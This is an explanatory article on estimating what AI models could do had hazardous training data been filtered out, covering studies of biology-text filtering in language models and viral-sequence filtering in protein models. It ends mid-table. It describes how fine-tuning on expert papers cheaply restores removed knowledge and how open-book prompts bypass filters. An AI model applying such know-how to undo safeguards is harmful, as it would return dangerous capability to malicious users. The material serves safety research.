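# Estimating what an AI model could do if specific training data had been left out

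## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Data filtering is the removal of chosen material from an AI model's training data before training starts. Developers have long filtered out spam and duplicates, and some now also filter to keep a model from acquiring a dangerous ability, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. A developer who says a model lacks an ability because of the filter is making a counterfactual claim that the model would have had different abilities with different training data. The direct check is to train the model twice, once with the material and once without, but hardly anyone can afford that at the size of current commercial models. Researchers have therefore developed cheaper ways to estimate what the second model would be like. These estimates vary greatly in how well they agree with real retraining and in how strongly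 they can support an argument that a model is safe.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, which are its internal numbers, to better predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). Biological models do the same with protein or DNA sequences. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, for instance to make it answer questions in a chat. Loss measures the model's prediction error on some set of text, so lower is better. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a probability of about 5% on a typical token, and a loss of 3.4 to about 3.3%.

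Hazardous data is the text or sequences thought to teach a dangerous ability. A developer trains a filtered model from scratch without this data, and trains its unfiltered twin the same way on all the data. The forget domain is the subject whose knowledge should be removed, and the retain domain is everything the model should keep. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) chose medicine as the forget domain and included neighbouring biology in the retain domain. They chose medicine because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show a truly dangerous ability, a compromise common to most of this research.

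### The quantity to estimate

Let $A$ be a training procedure (the model's design, the amount of compute, every setting except the data), $D$ the full dataset and $H$ the hazardous part of it. Training also depends on chance, through the random starting weights and the order in which the data arrive. Call that randomness $s$, and let $T$ be the model's score on some test of the ability. The quantity at issue is then

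$$Q = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\,T(A(D \setminus H,\ s))\,\big],$$

the expected ability of a model trained by procedure $A$ on $D$ without $H$, averaged over the randomness of training.

$Q$ is an average over training runs because two runs on identical data produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes training as drawing one sample from a distribution of possible models, with the dataset fixing the distribution. In a toy regression task from the paper, removing one particular example shifted the mean prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A developer releases a single model, so the average can hide a safety risk. If a filter left average ability low but one run in twenty still produced a capable model, $Q$ would look acceptable, but the released model might be one of the capable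 ones.

A different question concerns one particular model: what would this model, with its own seed and its own data order, have been like without $H$? Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the two questions by splitting the error of any estimate $\hat{Q}$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(\hat{Q} - T_s)^2\big] = (\hat{Q} - Q)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_s(T_s),$$

where $T_s$ is the score of the run with randomness $s$. A better method can shrink the first term. Nothing can shrink the second while the seed is free to vary, because that part of the difference between models does not come from the data at all. Fix the seed and the order, and the second term vanishes.

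One can measure the single-model quantity instead of estimating it, but each comparison takes two full training runs. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 language models of 124 million parameters each, with eight seeds in each of four conditions. In three of the conditions, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a single early batch with a row containing a 194-token passage. Runs with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical until that step, so all later differences came from that row. Fifty steps later, models that had seen a fluent passage predicted it better than models that had not, by about 0.04 in loss, at all eight seeds. By the end of training, that difference was too small to detect, but the weights had moved by 44% of the distance between two runs with different seeds. Even in this clean case, one could conclude that the text changed the model or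 that it didn't, depending on whether one looks at weights or behaviour. The fading is weak evidence about filters, because seeing one passage once is very different from seeing a whole subject thousands of times.

### What the definition leaves open

$Q$ looks like a single number, but several choices are tucked inside $A$ and $T$, and each can change the answer.

A developer who removes data can train on less or fill the space with other text. If the filter works on single tokens rather than whole documents, the developer can also use what Rathi and Radford call loss masking, in which the model still sees the hazardous tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Or the developer can replace those tokens with a placeholder, so that the model never sees them. Both token-level methods count as removing the data, but they can give different results. Judging by the fine-tuning comparisons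 that Rathi and Radford report for their largest models, the placeholder version needed roughly four times as many tokens of medical text as the masked version to match an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data.

The value of $Q$ also depends on compute. The same filter can produce a small gap between small models and a large gap between large ones, so a value of $Q$ is incomplete without a model size. Training after pretraining may matter too. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compares filtered models with several substitutes that need less compute, and lists as unknown the effect of later chat and instruction training, which could strengthen or weaken the separation between domains.

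Finally, the score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. Before instruction tuning, Rathi and Radford's models answered 23% of a set of held-out multiple-choice questions correctly, about what guessing among four options would give. After fine-tuning on some 122,000 questions of the same kinds, they reached 66%. Part of that rise may be new learning, but much of it presumably came from learning how to answer such questions at all, so a tester who relied on the first score would probably have underestimated what the models knew.

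### Whether the filtered model exists

Counterfactual claims about filtering come up in two quite different situations.

Sometimes a developer has trained a model on all the data, found a worrying ability, and wants to know whether a filter would have prevented it. No filtered model exists to test, so the developer can only estimate what it could do.

In other cases the developer did filter the training data, and anyone with access to the resulting model can test its abilities directly. The filter's effect is still counterfactual, because it depends on how an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data would perform. Such a model may never have been trained, as with some genome models that exclude viral sequences. Without the filter, the model might have been no more capable, because it was too small or because the public data contained little of use.

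The credit question and the safety question are different, though people tend to confuse them. Suppose experts judge that a score of 50% on some test marks a dangerous level of ability, and that the unfiltered twin scores 80% and the filtered model 55%. The filter has lowered the score by 25 percentage points, but the filtered model is still dangerous. If both had scored 30%, the filter would have made no difference on that test, yet neither model would have reached the dangerous level. A safety claim needs an upper bound on the ability of the model in use. The difference between the two models' scores measures the filter's effect, which is worth knowing before recommending filters to others, but it doesn't provide that bound.

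Testing the filtered model directly does not easily give an upper limit on its capabilities either. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds, since a better prompt or more fine-tuning might always have drawn out more. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls this a commonplace. The problem arose in practice when outside reviewers objected that DeepMind's tests observed behaviour on specific tasks, while the company claimed that a capability was absent (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats the problem statistically and gives a limit on how much confidence a safety argument can draw from a benchmark on which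 nothing bad turned up. Subtracting one model's score from another's is, if anything, less informative, because each score is only a lower bound on what that model can do, and the difference between two lower bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the difference in capability.

Filtering training data is appealing because it provides a reason to expect a model to lack certain knowledge without relying on how the model behaves in a test. The strength of that reason depends on how much the model can learn from the data that remains.

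### Yardsticks

The most familiar measure is accuracy above chance. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores about 25%, and only the margin above that shows knowledge. For dangerous subjects, the test is usually a stand-in benchmark of harmless questions whose scores correlate with the dangerous ability. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it can't distinguish between models that are too weak to beat chance. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They ran these exams only on models of 1.8 billion parameters because their smaller models, even unfiltered, were too weak to give a usable signal on such tests. A near-chance score is evidence that filtering worked only if a matching unfiltered model does clearly better.

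Loss on text from the forget domain can be measured at every model size and changes smoothly. But it is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in a virology paper are ordinary English. In the example sentences that Roland and colleagues examined token by token, removing the data raised the loss on a few specialist terms and barely changed it elsewhere. A small rise in average loss can therefore mean a large rise on the terms that matter.

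How much is a rise from 3.0 to 3.4? The compute ratio translates it into training effort. It is the share of the unfiltered twin's training compute at which the twin had already reached the loss that the altered model ends with. A ratio of 1 means no damage, and 0.1 means that the altered model is as good on that text as the twin was a tenth of the way through. The calculation needs a curve relating loss to compute. If loss falls as a power of compute, $L \propto C^{-\alpha}$, then

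$$\frac{C_{\text{twin}}}{C_{\text{equivalent}}} = \left(\frac{3.4}{3.0}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the exponent on the right is 20 and the ratio is 0.08, so the rise is equivalent to about a 12-fold loss of compute. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the exponent is 10 and the ratio is 0.29, so the same rise is equivalent to only about a 3.5-fold loss.

Published exponents do differ by this much, mostly because some fits subtract a floor, an irreducible loss that no amount of compute would remove, and others don't. A survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds values near 0.05 in studies that fit a plain power law and about 0.12 to 0.15 in fits that first subtract a floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) likewise finds that ignoring the floor changes the exponent for loss against model size by nearly a factor of two. Using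 an exponent from one kind of fit in the other gives misleading results. The best-known fit with a floor has an exponent of 0.154 and a floor of 1.69. With both values, the rise in loss from 3.0 to 3.4 is equivalent to a 5.6-fold reduction in compute, but with the same exponent and no floor, the result is 2.3-fold. The choice of floor matters much less when the floor and exponent come from one fit to the same data. Two such fits in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, one with almost no floor and one with a floor near 1.0, give about 14-fold and 12-fold for this example.

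The fits diverge outside the range of the data, which is where extreme ratios tend to come from. Rathi and Radford report that token filtering slowed their largest models 7,000-fold on medical text, against about 30-fold for document filtering. Their models spanned only about a 100-fold range of compute, so the larger figure seems to rest on extending the unfiltered twin's curve well below the smallest model they trained. It is safer to treat that figure as "very large" than as a measurement. Their curve also compares models of different sizes, whereas Roland and colleagues' curve follows a single model through training, so the two groups' numbers are not interchangeable.

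The ratio is also unlikely to be zero. In a test by Roland and colleagues on children's stories, a small model that had never trained on stories about deadlines still reached a ratio of 0.65 on them. Much of predicting any text is knowing the language, and Roland and colleagues suspect that this knowledge is most of what a small model learns.

The last measure is how much data or compute it takes to bring a removed ability back to the twin's level. It matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then fine-tune it. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the altered model until it matched the twin and measured the compute this took. Roland and colleagues instead limited fine-tuning to about half a million tokens and measured how much of the ability returned, which tests the removal against an adversary with limited resources.

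How fast a model could later learn the excluded material has to be measured separately, because the other measures do not determine it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that complete filtering makes a model's weights statistically independent of the excluded data, provided that the harmful and harmless data were independent to begin with, which they rarely are in practice. Even then, the model could learn the material quickly or slowly. Rescaling some of the attention weights, without changing a model's outputs, was enough to reverse which of two models learned faster.

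### The kinds of evidence and their cost

Full retraining comes closest to the definition of $Q$, but it takes a complete training run for each filter, and more than one to get a meaningful average over seeds. Roland and colleagues wanted five versions of a model with different subjects removed, and filtering took five times the compute of one ordinary run. Their alternative trains the sensitive subjects into separate modules that can be switched off afterwards, which gives all five versions for about the compute of a single run.

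Training a proxy model a tenth as large takes only about a hundredth of the compute, because developers usually increase the training data in proportion to the model's size, so compute grows with roughly the square of size. The proxy's results must then be extrapolated to the full-sized model. Unlearning starts from the finished unfiltered model and changes it until it behaves as if it had not learned the data, which typically takes only a short stretch of extra training.

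Gradient estimates, of which the influence function is the main example, require no retraining. They calculate how a model's output would shift if a training example counted for slightly less, then extrapolate to leaving it out. For each test question, the exact calculation in *MAGIC* takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. But one calculation covers every training example, so it can replace a very large number of retraining runs. The common approximations need a lot of computation up front, then little for each further question.

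## Language models trained with weapons-related text removed

Few groups have fully retrained models to study knowledge relevant to weapons. In the largest such study described in detail, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on a full dataset and others on versions without text about dangerous biology. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, released the models so that others could test them.

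Each model trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion were used for annealing, the final phase of pretraining. Half of the annealing text came from web pages, and the rest was mostly scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and question-and-answer text. O'Brien and colleagues included more science in this phase than is usual, because filtering can't show much effect if the model trained on unfiltered data has learned little about the subject.

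### The filter

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from research papers on biology with possible weapons uses. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the dataset. The rest go to a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned to estimate how likely a text is to contain hazardous material. Filtering adds less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

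The "strong filter" uses only the blocklist and removes every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. The "weak filter" treats the pretraining data the same way but also uses the small language model on the annealing data, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

The blocklist errs on the side of removal. On a labelled test set, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Most of the labelled hazardous text was scientific papers or machine-made rewrites of them, so the catch rate for other kinds of sources is less certain.

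The filtered models trained on as many tokens as their unfiltered counterpart. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed text by repeating a little of the remaining text or, under the weak filter, by adding documents that the small language model had cleared. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of replacing hazardous text with other text, and simply training on less text might have a slightly different effect.

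### Rebuilding the test

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge indirectly, using WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions that experts designed around topics related to biological threats.

A model can score 46%, well above chance, without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest option. The otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data scored only 52.8%, so a lower score after filtering might mean that a model knew less, or just that it had become worse at taking tests.

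To find questions that could be answered without being read, O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger language models only the answer options. The models picked the right option 50% to 55% of the time. All three got the same 405 questions right, and the researchers set those aside as shortcut questions. They call the other 868 the robust set.

They also made a cloze version from 1,076 questions that make sense without a list of options. The model sees only the question. The researchers calculate the probability it gives to each of the four answers, adjust for length, and count the most probable answer as its choice. Because the model can't compare the options, many test-taking tricks stop working.

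Models can still guess some answers in the robust set. With the 405 shortcut questions subtracted from their totals, the larger models scored 34%, 29% and 27% on the remaining 868 without seeing the question text. The filtered models, which could read the questions, scored 34% and 35%. Much of their margin over chance could therefore be guesswork, although a 6.9-billion-parameter model may guess less well than models several times its size.

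A failed side experiment gives another reason to doubt that the scores measure only knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology documents to the annealing data, hoping to make the hazardous material harder to learn later. But the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology often went up. False documents shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the extra text about biology helped the models exploit patterns in the tests.

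### What filtering changed

The table gives the main scores in per cent. MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects, and the last row averages its score with those from three tests of common sense and reading.

| Test | Unfiltered twin | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP-Bio, shortcut questions | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| WMDP-Bio, robust set | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
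| WMDP-Bio, cloze version | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

On the robust set, filtering removed about half of the score above chance. The twin scored 18.2 points above chance, compared with 9.7 for the model trained with the strong filter and 8.9 for the one trained with the weak filter. On the cloze version, the twin scored 11.3 points above chance. The strong filter removed all of that margin, and the weak filter removed 84% of it.

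The same filter removed half of the measured knowledge or nearly all of it, depending on the question format. The multiple-choice figure seems more appropriate for a safety claim, because a model that can recognise the right answer only when it sees all four options may still know something useful. The cloze version would not detect that knowledge.

The filtered models probably did not do worse simply because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the twin and the weakly filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both models gained about two points on the robust set, and the gap between them stayed at just under ten points.

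Filtering did little harm to other abilities. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter lowered it by 0.1. The weakly filtered model's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. That gain should not be credited to the filter, because O'Brien and colleagues report the unfiltered twin's LAMBADA score as 47.1% in one table and 51.9% in another. They also claim no damage only for subjects outside biology. More than half of the flagged test documents were harmless, so some loss of ordinary biology knowledge would not be surprising.

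### How far to trust the comparison

O'Brien and colleagues report one model for each filter setting, so each estimate of $Q$ comes from a single training run. The error bars in their charts come from repeating the attacks on a finished model, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the model were retrained with a different random seed.

Still, chance in training probably doesn't explain the gap. Besides the strong and weak filters, O'Brien and colleagues tried two other combinations of the same stages. All four filtered models scored between 34% and 37% on the robust set and between 24% and 27% on the cloze version, far below the unfiltered model's 43% and 36%. The four appear to branch from two pretraining runs, so they aren't independent, and there is only one unfiltered model to compare them with. But random variation large enough to create the gap would probably have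 spread the filtered models' scores more widely.

The scores are also noisy because there are only 868 questions. A score near 35% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The gap between the filtered models and the unfiltered model is several times larger, but the difference between the strong and weak filters is too small to distinguish from noise.

Repeating the training runs would have been expensive. Each model took about 15,600 hours on high-end graphics processors (GPUs), or five days on 128 of them. The team's compute contract for all its pretraining runs was $476,000.

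A more serious limitation is that the filter and the test share a source. The blocklist came from a collection of papers that includes those the WMDP-Bio questions were based on, so the filter targeted the tested knowledge unusually well. A developer who wants to remove a real weapons capability has no such list of everything that contributes to it, and a filter that halves a benchmark score might reduce the real ability by less.

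The unfiltered twin was also a weak model. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio and spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments. Other open models of about the same size, trained on far more data, scored 66% to 72% in their tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety evaluation of an open coding model, lists four larger models at 78% to 86%. Filtering might work less well on a stronger model, which could infer missing facts from what it did learn. Or the measured effect might be larger, because the unfiltered twin's higher score would leave more room for a drop.

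### Anthropic's smaller effect

The AI company Anthropic ran a similar comparison on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a small fine-tuned language model to score every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, drawing on a larger pool of text so that both datasets had the same number of examples. They describe the models' size only as "medium".

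Their headline result is a 33% reduction in harmful capability. On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with chance at 25%. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8, so the share of the above-chance score that disappeared is

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 1 - \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.33.$$

In absolute terms, the filtered model's accuracy was 2.9 percentage points lower, or about three fewer correct answers per hundred questions. Describing the drop as "a third" is also correct, but makes it sound much larger.

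The experiment is fairly good evidence that the filter had some effect. Chen and colleagues report each score with an uncertainty of ±0.4 points. If that is a standard error, the 2.9-point difference is about five times its standard error, and the 33% could plausibly be from 22% to 44%. The true range is probably wider. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the ±0.4 includes differences between training runs, and they picked the threshold after comparing several on the same tests, which tends to favour lucky results.

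Anthropic's unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, too low to show much about what the filter would do to a capable model. Some of those points may have come from guesswork, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, well above either of Anthropic's models on its own selection of questions. There is also no obvious way to extrapolate, because Anthropic's result is compatible with very different effects on a model that scores 85% unfiltered. If filtering removed a third of the score above chance, the score would fall to 65%, which might be an important difference. If it removed 2.9 points, the score would fall to 82%, and hardly anyone would notice.

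One of the filters that Chen and colleagues rejected added a second check, using a type of classifier that had ranked first in advance tests at telling hazardous documents from harmless ones. The model trained on data from this combined filter scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the machine-written documents in the advance tests differed too much from real pretraining text. Good accuracy on labelled examples therefore didn't guarantee that a filter would work, and they discovered the problem only by retraining the model.

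### When the answer is in the prompt

A filtered model may still be able to use a missing fact if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, which a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the model being tested gets only the question. In the open-book version, it also gets the abstract containing the answer.

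The filtered models scored close to chance in the closed-book version. When given the abstract, they did nearly as well as their unfiltered counterpart. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the work, suggests that the small remaining gap may exist because models perform best when they combine what they read in the abstract with what they already know. Circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's processing of chosen topics, stopped models from using the abstracts, but no defence withstood the combination of fine-tuning and open-book questions.

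Closed-book scores may badly underestimate what many current AI systems can do, because those systems can search the web. In the notation used earlier, the filter greatly lowers $Q$ if $T$ is a closed-book test but barely lowers it if $T$ is an open-book one. Anyone who claims that filtering removed a dangerous capability therefore has to specify whether they mean ability with or without reference material.

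But the open-book test was also very easy in one respect, because the abstract always contained the answer and O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. A real project would involve finding the right sources, judging which to believe and combining them, and a filtered model might be worse at all of this. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if a model can find the information with a search tool, a person could often use the same tool without the model, so the model may add little.

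The result may even be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. The company could train one filtered model and give trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, access to a database of the missing knowledge.

Filtering also seems to be better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at preventing harmful tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of which was trained on data with toxic and other harmful text removed. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with a few examples in the prompt. Their explanation is that precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any special information. This explanation fits the results, but they proposed it after seeing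 similar findings elsewhere, and one pair of small models is a weak test of it.

### How long the gap lasts

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on expert-selected papers about the hazardous subject to test how well filtering works once a model's weights are public. After about 300 million tokens, the models' scores had risen but were still below those of an otherwise identical unfiltered model. Far less additional training undid the effects of unlearning and similar methods applied after the original training.

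EleutherAI calls the filtered models "tamper-resistant" in its paper's title, but it uses the term in a limited sense. It counts a filter as resistant if the model stays below the unfiltered baseline after the extra training. It doesn't expect a filter to withstand unlimited good data, and hopes mainly to stop people who have little data.

Three hundred million tokens is about 0.06% of the tokens used to pretrain each model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that this much extra training costs less than $100. They estimate that it takes about ten hours on a single GPU, which comes to $50 at $5 an hour.

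Once the weights are public, $50 of computing can partly undo a precaution built into a training run of over 15,000 GPU-hours, so the safeguard could be seen as almost worthless. Maiwald and colleagues treat the 300 million tokens of training this buys as enough to restore the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models hadn't fully caught up by then. Nobody has measured the price of a full recovery, though it may not be much higher. O'Brien and colleagues say that someone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost.

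The other reading is that computing was never the main obstacle, because an attacker also needs the right text. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and they cover only harmless stand-in knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues expect truly hazardous material to be harder to assemble, and Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that their price assumes a suitable dataset already exists. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues also show that the choice of text matters, because training on high-scoring documents that their filter had removed restored less of the lost performance than training on the same amount of expert-selected papers. However, the $200,000 covered test questions as well as papers, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that no one knows how the effort put into a dataset relates to the damage it can do.

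The two readings differ in who the adversary is. Filtering is a real obstacle for people who lack the relevant text, but only a minor one for a skilled group that already has it. Such a group presumably needs the model's knowledge less, though it could still benefit from a model trained on thousands of papers. The $50 figure matters much less if the model's weights stay private, because outsiders can't freely retrain it.

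Slow relearning also doesn't prove that the knowledge was missing. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* reversed the order of relearning speed between the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* without changing their outputs. Their relearning time therefore depended partly on something other than what the filter had removed. This objection doesn't affect the difference in their scores before any extra training.

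How well filtering holds up under further training depends greatly on the subject removed and the measure used. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of models with up to 1 billion parameters. After further training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, their largest filtered model predicted such papers as well as its unfiltered counterpart did. The *Deep Ignorance* models withstood 300 million tokens of further training, about 3,000 times as many.

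The two figures are compatible. Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on medical papers, and part of any early improvement probably comes from adapting to how such papers are written. The unfiltered twin had trained on educational web pages and had no special practice with that style either, so its loss wasn't hard to match. Answering a multiple-choice question about a specific fact depends much more on knowing the fact. The experiments also differ in model size and the breadth of the subject. The amount of training text needed for recovery in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to the amount needed in another that uses a different measure. By actively training against medical text throughout pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi could raise the amount needed in their largest model about 20-fold, but only to about 2 million tokens.

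### Larger models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a matched comparison on hazardous text using a model known to have more than 6.9 billion parameters. Anthropic's models might be larger, but the company hasn't disclosed their size.

In the largest later comparison, Roland and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology among the removed subjects. As model size increased, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew on the removed subjects and stayed small on the rest. Rathi and Radford saw the same trend for medicine in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Both results suggest that the effect in *Deep Ignorance* wouldn't disappear in a somewhat larger model.

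Roland and colleagues' experiments don't replicate *Deep Ignorance*. Their main tests measured how well models predicted specialist text, not whether they could answer questions about it. They also assembled the virology papers as a separate dataset, so they knew exactly which documents to leave out. A developer filtering the open web has to find the hazardous documents first, and will miss some. If Roland and colleagues used the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, their 5-billion-parameter model saw about 100 billion tokens and used roughly an eighth of the training compute of a *Deep Ignorance* model, a larger gap than the difference in size suggests.

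Cost is one reason for the lack of larger tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives another, which is that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter didn't work, and may then have to start again. Companies that already filter their data could supply some of the missing evidence without a new experiment, but their published model descriptions often omit even the amount of text removed.

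## Protein and genome models trained without viral sequences

Protein models are small enough for researchers to retrain many times, which shows the effects of a filter more fully than a single pair of language models can. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids in millions of known chains. The research organisation Biohub explains that evolution tends to preserve proteins that work, so a model that predicts which amino acids evolution selects also learns something about how proteins function. Vaccine designers can use such a model to predict how a mutation would affect a viral protein, but so could someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. Some developers therefore leave viral sequences out of the training data.

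### A grid of retrained models

Maiwald and colleagues trained 23 models from scratch, using the design of ESM-2, a popular protein model. The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on the full dataset of about 50 million proteins and the others on filtered versions of it.

The four filters were nested, so each removed everything that the narrower ones did. The narrowest removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the dataset. The second extended this to viruses that infect any eukaryote (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus), removing 0.26%. The third removed all viral proteins, 0.88% of the dataset, and the widest also removed non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones, for a total of 4.8%. At the 3-billion-parameter size, Maiwald and colleagues trained only an unfiltered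 model and models with the two widest filters.

Every model trained on about 315 billion tokens, where a token is one amino acid. The models trained on filtered data therefore saw the remaining proteins slightly more often.

Maiwald and colleagues used three kinds of test:

- The first was loss on proteins that none of the models had trained on, 5,161 of them viral and 3,000 non-viral.
- The second compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using 31 sets of experiments on viral proteins and 186 on others. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the mutations in the same order as the experiments and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
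- The third was predicting which distant parts of a chain touch each other when the protein folds.

### An effect that grows with model size

The table shows how removing all viral proteins from the training data changed each model's performance on viral proteins, compared with the unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Rise in loss | Change in rank correlation for mutations |
|---|---|---|
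| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

A rise of 0.173 in loss means the probability the model typically gives to the correct amino acid falls by about 16%. The widest filter raised the largest model's loss by about 0.26, which corresponds to a fall of about 23% in that probability. On the folding test, removing all viral proteins lowered the largest model's precision by 2.8 percentage points.

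On the mutation test, the drop is statistically distinguishable from zero only in the two largest models. If Maiwald and colleagues had stopped at 150 million parameters, they would have found no clear effect on this test, which is probably the closest to practical use. Rathi and Radford, and Roland and colleagues, also found that the effect of filtering grows with model size in language models.

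The filters barely affected performance on non-viral proteins. Loss on these proteins changed by at most 0.008 at any model size, and the largest model's precision on the folding test for them rose by 0.6 points. This is a cleaner separation than anyone has achieved with text about weapons, presumably partly because protein databases record which organism each sequence came from. The filter can use that record, whereas the one in *Deep Ignorance* had to classify text by its content.

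Both the filtered and unfiltered models improved with size, but the gap widened because the unfiltered ones improved faster. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for those trained without viral proteins, or 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

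For a safety claim, the 36% matters more than the widening gap because it means a larger filtered model is still better at viral proteins than a smaller filtered one. If some level of ability would be dangerous, filtering may only increase the model size needed to reach it.

Some of that remaining ability probably comes from what all proteins have in common. In the two largest models, filtering harmed predictions of how well a mutated viral protein functions more than predictions of whether it stays stable. A model could plausibly learn about stability from any protein, whereas what a viral protein needs to function is more specific to viruses. But only six of the viral experiments measured stability, so the pattern is no more than suggestive.

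Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so their significance tests measure variation between test proteins, not between training runs. The loss gap grows at every step across five sizes, which is unlikely to result from chance in training, so the general trend seems reliable, though the exact size of any one gap is less certain.

The runs also lasted only 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. With the widest filter, the 650-million-parameter model's gap in viral loss grew from 0.058 early in training to 0.147 at the end and was still growing. Longer training would probably have made the filters look more effective.

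### One viral family behind the average

Most of the measured effect comes from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In the largest model trained without viral proteins, they account for about 77.5% of the total rise in loss, counting only families with at least 20 test proteins. The family with the next largest share accounts for less than 7%.

The drop on the mutation tests was also concentrated in some virus families. The average change was −0.124, but the drop was 0.342 on six sets of experiments on retroviruses and much smaller for several other families, including 0.018 on nine sets for the influenza family and 0.010 on five sets for a family of viruses that infect bacteria. Flaviviruses, the family that includes dengue and yellow fever, had an average drop of 0.294, but with only three sets of experiments, the confidence interval includes zero.

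One can work out what is left after removing the two families with the largest drops. If $x$ is the average change on the other 22 sets of experiments, then

$$\frac{6(-0.342) + 3(-0.294) + 22x}{31} = -0.124,$$

which gives $x \approx -0.04$. Nine of the 31 sets therefore produce about three quarters of the average drop, and the typical change on the rest is a third of the headline figure.

Sorting the test proteins by the kind of virus they come from makes the problem for a safety claim clearer. These are the results for the 650-million-parameter model trained without viral proteins:

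| Source of the viral proteins | Test proteins | Rise in loss | Share of total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
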